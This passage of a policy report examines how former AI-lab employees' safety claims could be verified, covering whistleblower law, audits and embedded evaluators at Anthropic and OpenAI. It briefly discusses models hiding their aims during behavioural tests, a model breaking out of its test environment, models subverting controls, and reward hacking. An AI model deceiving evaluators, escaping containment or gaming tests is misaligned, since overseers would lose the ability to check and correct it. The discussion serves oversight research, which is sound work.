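Sutskever's case is less favorable to the company. Some reporters described his exit as a safety protest, although nothing in his friendly farewell supported that. But the 2023 memo he later confirmed in court shows they were right to suspect a grievance, though it was mainly about Altman's honesty, not resources for safety.

He also wrote his farewell while OpenAI was still using its restrictive exit contracts, so the friendly tone is weak evidence of what he thought. Hinton's post is more persuasive because no private memo contradicting it has since come out.

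The press has exaggerated other departures in smaller ways. For example, accounts of the February 2026 exits grouped the two xAI co-founders with people who had raised safety concerns. In such cases the company can fairly complain about the coverage, but not about the person who left.

### Corrected claims and the shortage of refutations

Kokotajlo was right that OpenAI threatened to cancel equity, but the company's denial that it carried out the threat has held up better than any of its other denials.

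Kokotajlo never said his forecast dates were certain, so his changes to them are ordinary updates rather than retractions. Campbell qualified her criticism but did not withdraw it when she conceded in court that OpenAI was probably safer than xAI.

The clearest retractions have come from the companies. Microsoft reversed its denial about the India test, and Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its models' break-ins. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but both episodes are a reason not to treat a company's first account as final.

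No document or ruling appears to have refuted a major claim by a departing researcher outright. This may be because these researchers are mostly accurate. They worked at the labs, and anyone who invented an incident would risk a lawsuit and the contempt of colleagues who knew it was false. But many of their claims, such as Leike's about safety culture, are too vague for any record to refute.

For the more specific claims, a company's silence is stronger evidence when the company would be likely to publish a record refuting the claim. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If the company would release any refuting record it had 9 times in 10, its silence should raise the reader's confidence in the claim from 50 percent to about 91 percent. If it would release one only 3 times in 10, because its lawyers usually advise against doing so, its silence should raise that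 confidence to only about 59 percent.

How much a company's silence counts against it varies from case to case. OpenAI could publish the Superalignment team's share of its computing power for 2023 without hurting anyone, and chips from that year are no longer much of a commercial secret, so its silence there is weak evidence against it. Opening Beiermeister's personnel file would expose the colleague who complained, so OpenAI would be expected to stay silent whether or not the accusation was true.

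## Why former employees' claims are rarely verified independently

OpenAI could settle the argument over the Superalignment team's computing power by publishing its usage logs, but it doesn't have to release them when outsiders ask. The same problem affects most departing researchers' claims, even those that are easy to check in principle. For example, an engineer might resign from a large lab because it released a model without running a test that its own safety policy required. The lab either ran the test or did not, but it doesn't have to show outsiders the records that would settle the question.

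### How a claim about a skipped test stalls

A former employee's post may leave out the details needed to check its claim. Confidentiality terms usually outlast the job, so a cautious lawyer would remove the date and the names of the model and the test. A sentence like "we did not always follow our own process" carries little legal risk, but no record could confirm or refute it. Readers also can't tell whether the wording is vague for legal reasons or because the case is weak.

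A reporter might get the details in private and then look for a second witness. Perhaps ten people would know whether a particular test took place. Those who still work at the lab could lose their jobs and unvested equity by talking, and they may remember the researchers OpenAI fired over alleged leaks. If two of the ten do talk to several reporters, different newspapers may unknowingly rely on the same two people.

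If a former employee claims that a lab skipped a particular test, the lab would probably reply that it had tested the model extensively, which could be true even if it skipped that one. The lab also holds the only records. It could quickly refute a false claim by publishing a dated results file, but an outsider trying to prove a true one would need the complete test log or a message in which somebody decided to skip the test. A true claim can therefore go unproved for years.

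No US agency has to investigate a former employee's post. California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the European Commission can fine labs under the AI Act, but neither has to open a case when a former employee makes an accusation. A lawsuit could force the lab to produce its log, but a skipped test that harmed no one usually gives no one grounds to sue. If a harmed user did sue, the judge might let the lab keep the log confidential, or the parties might settle. The court might also decide the case on other grounds, as happened when a court dismissed Musk's suit against OpenAI because he filed it too late.

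Publicly checking a claim requires a specific accusation, an independent witness, access to the relevant log and permission to publish what it contains. If each had a 70 percent chance of being available, independently of the others, all four would be available only 24 percent of the time. One leaked document can supply most of them at once, as OpenAI's exit contracts did.

### Dangerous conduct that breaks no law

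The engineer could also report the skipped test to the government. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people who report misconduct, but many of these laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, uses almost the same example. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a risk without breaking any law.

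The limit makes some sense, since a court can decide whether a company broke a statute more easily than whether an engineer's fear was reasonable. But it works poorly for AI, because legislators have not yet written rules for many of the dangers that worry researchers.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes gaps in US law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. Federal protections for private-sector workers apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of legal violations, with New York an exception. The paper concludes that it is unclear whether the law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment, as one did in July 2026,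 and warned a government body.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised this problem in their "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns," and they asked AI companies to make four promises:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
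- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The anonymous channel would help the imagined engineer most, because someone other than the engineer's managers could ask for the test log. The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, since the employee would decide whether the other channels had failed. All four were voluntary promises that a company could later withdraw.

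### SB 53 and the European rules

California's SB 53 has legally required some whistleblower protection since January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues criticize its threshold as high, because it protects warnings about a danger only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But the act also protects reports that a company has violated SB 53. This matters more for skipped tests, because the largest developers must now follow the safety frameworks they publish under the act. Skipping a test that such a framework requires can therefore be illegal even if nobody was in danger.

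An employee's protection for reporting a skipped test depends on which document contains the test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and its framework for legal compliance is less extensive. To qualify for protection, an engineer who reported that Anthropic had skipped a test found only in the voluntary policy might have to argue that the danger was catastrophic.

The European Union's AI Act builds on an existing whistleblower protection directive, Bommasani and colleagues wrote, and it includes a right to complain to a market surveillance authority about violations of the act. These rules also center on illegal conduct, but the act imposes safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, so more kinds of dangerous conduct are illegal. It is less clear how much the rules would help an engineer in San Francisco who was fired by an American employer for complaining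 to EU authorities.

### The federal bill

Senator Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office said restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage current and former employees from talking to the federal government. The bill would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company broke no law. It would also override the arbitration clauses that keep such disputes out of open court.

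Senate bill S. 1792 would protect an engineer who reported concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager, according to Legisletter's guide to the bill. If the employer retaliated, the engineer could win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would not protect a post on X in the same way, so the public might still not learn of the concerns.

Twenty-two groups endorsed the bill in a letter to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. The committee had taken no action on it by June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered an amendment to the defense bill that Congress passes every year, with nearly the same protections but extended to contractors. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defense bill by mid-October,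 according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Congress was still working on it in early December, so the protections were not yet law.

Two other proposals are further behind. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower provisions. In October three House members introduced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies regulated by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Jan Schakowsky's office. The FTC polices deceptive business practices, so the House bill might cover the engineer if the lab had told customers that it ran the test.

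Lab employees have rarely used official channels in ways the public can see. The clearest case, an anonymous 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts, has had no public outcome. Saunders took his concerns to a Senate subcommittee that September. There appears to be no public record of anyone using SB 53's whistleblower protections, and the best-known accusation under that law came from the Midas Project, which compared OpenAI's published documents. Employees may have made other reports that the public can't see, because agencies normally keep them confidential.

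### The companies' reasons for secrecy

Labs have reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details about computing or training, is commercially sensitive. Staff privacy is another reason, mainly in disputes about dismissals.

Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with security and trade secrets, but argue that AI companies could disclose much more than they do now before that happens. In their view, a company can describe a risk in general terms without helping attackers, and can warn the affected parties before it publishes a specific weakness. They also argue that it loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can share more sensitive material with the government alone.

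By these standards, the lab has a weak case for hiding a skipped test. Announcing that nobody had checked whether a model could help build a biological weapon might attract people who wanted to try, so the lab could reasonably wait to disclose this until it had run the test. After that, attackers would learn almost nothing from the test's date, and competitors little more. The lab could protect its staff by removing their names.

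Secrecy is easier to defend for some real claims. Records of how much computing power a team receives today would help competitors. Removing the name from a personnel file like Beiermeister's would not make it anonymous, because everyone knows whose it is. Some of the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's November 2026 assessment was so sensitive that METR struggled even to describe what was missing.

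### Audits, and what they could establish

An auditor can read confidential records and publish only the conclusions, as accountants do with company finances. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed such a system for AI labs in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Brundage and his coauthor Adler used to work at OpenAI. Other coauthors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would gain work if audits became normal.

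The four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much an auditor can establish without trusting the company. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. If a former employee claimed that the company had skipped a test, the auditor would largely have to accept the company's answer. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more internal information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. That would probably be enough to find the missing test if the company kept an honest test log.

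A lab could also falsify its log, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the lab only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues write that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. For now they would accept AAL-1 at most labs, but they want the leading ones to reach AAL-2 soon.

The proposed access would cover governance records, interviews with employees, the allocation of computing power and the inner workings of models, so it would bear on many of the disputes between labs and their former staff. To protect secrets, only a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive files, on the company's premises, and the board could receive the full report while the public gets a redacted one. Under the proposal, auditors would also disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

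The evidence for this comes mostly from other industries. Brundage and colleagues say companies already share secrets with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. Bommasani and colleagues cite energy companies, which knew more about their products' effects on the climate than they told policymakers. These comparisons show that outside checks are workable and that companies can hide dangers, but not how often an AI audit would catch a skipped test. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise."

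### When running the test isn't enough

An auditor who found the missing results would settle the engineer's accusation, but not whether the model was safe. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioral tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden aims. A model that hides its aims during a test produces the same results as a model with no hidden aims.

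How much an evaluator can learn from a passed test depends on how well a model can hide its aims. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden aim. If models without hidden aims pass 99 percent of the time and models with them pass 95 percent of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 9.6 percent. If models with hidden aims passed just 20 percent of the time, a pass would lower it to about 2.2 percent.

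Seth and Sankarapu compare the access that 21 laws, policies and other frameworks implicitly require with the access independent evaluators have, and call the difference the "audit gap." They rank SB 53 among the worst cases. Its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, would have required outside safety assessments, but SB 53 relies on disclosure even though it still deals with catastrophic risks. Their ratings involve judgment, and they based their measure of evaluators' access on agreements from 2024 and 2025, before evaluators began working inside the labs.

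Examining a model's internal activity may help. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple detectors that read this activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. But outside evaluators usually lack the access these detectors require, and Seth and Sankarapu do not think such methods are mature enough to close the gap alone.

Former employees' warnings about hidden aims are much harder to check than accusations that a test was skipped, because even a complete and accurate log could not show whether the warnings are true.

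### Evaluators inside the labs

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement on the grounds that testing a finished model shortly before its release reveals little about the company's procedures, or about models it uses internally long before then.

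METR's earlier access to Anthropic shows how limited outside reviews had been. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew partly on a draft of an internal review, the company's answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public report. A reviewer with that access can catch a weak argument but would have trouble discovering that someone had skipped a test and not mentioned it.

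On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. Six of them received company equipment, a workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Time | What it examines | Limits on publication |
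|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Safety commitments, incidents, models and their training | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI could detect it | OpenAI can redact confidential information; extra rule on staff conversations |
| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Misbehavior in one large training run, and possibly OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
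| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | The inner workings of models | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

METR's assignment at Anthropic is the broadest. In his September essay, Amodei said embedded evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. When Anthropic requires redactions, METR may say so and say whether its conclusions depend on them. METR's November assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where they have to trust METR, but they still can't check its reasoning.

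OpenAI and the evaluator agree on the scope of each assessment. METR sets its own priorities in its assessment, but only within one training run. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating to get a good score). Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thought the pilot fell short of that promise, though he praised the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

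OpenAI's rules bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo that the company had skipped a test, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the log, to publish the claim. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of the kind of testimony that former employees usually offer.

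Apollo has some protection against misuse of the rule. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo called its right to explain such limits essential to the agreement.

Critics also question how independent the evaluators are. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR had disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some lab staff. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR has since published conclusions that were awkward for the company. But Anthropic gave the access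 voluntarily, and the announcement describes no law that prevents it from ending the arrangement.

Funding is a more obvious problem with the consulting firm Accenture, which is also evaluating Anthropic's models. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying for the work but said that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

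None of these arrangements gives a former employee the right to have a claim checked. METR could probably investigate a skipped test at Anthropic, since its assignment covers the company's safety commitments, and Anthropic would struggle to argue that the answer could speed up a competitor. METR could check much less in Sharma's letter, which cited no incident or decision. At OpenAI, the announced assignments do not cover the computing power promised in 2023, the week of testing before GPT-4o or the reasons for anyone's dismissal.
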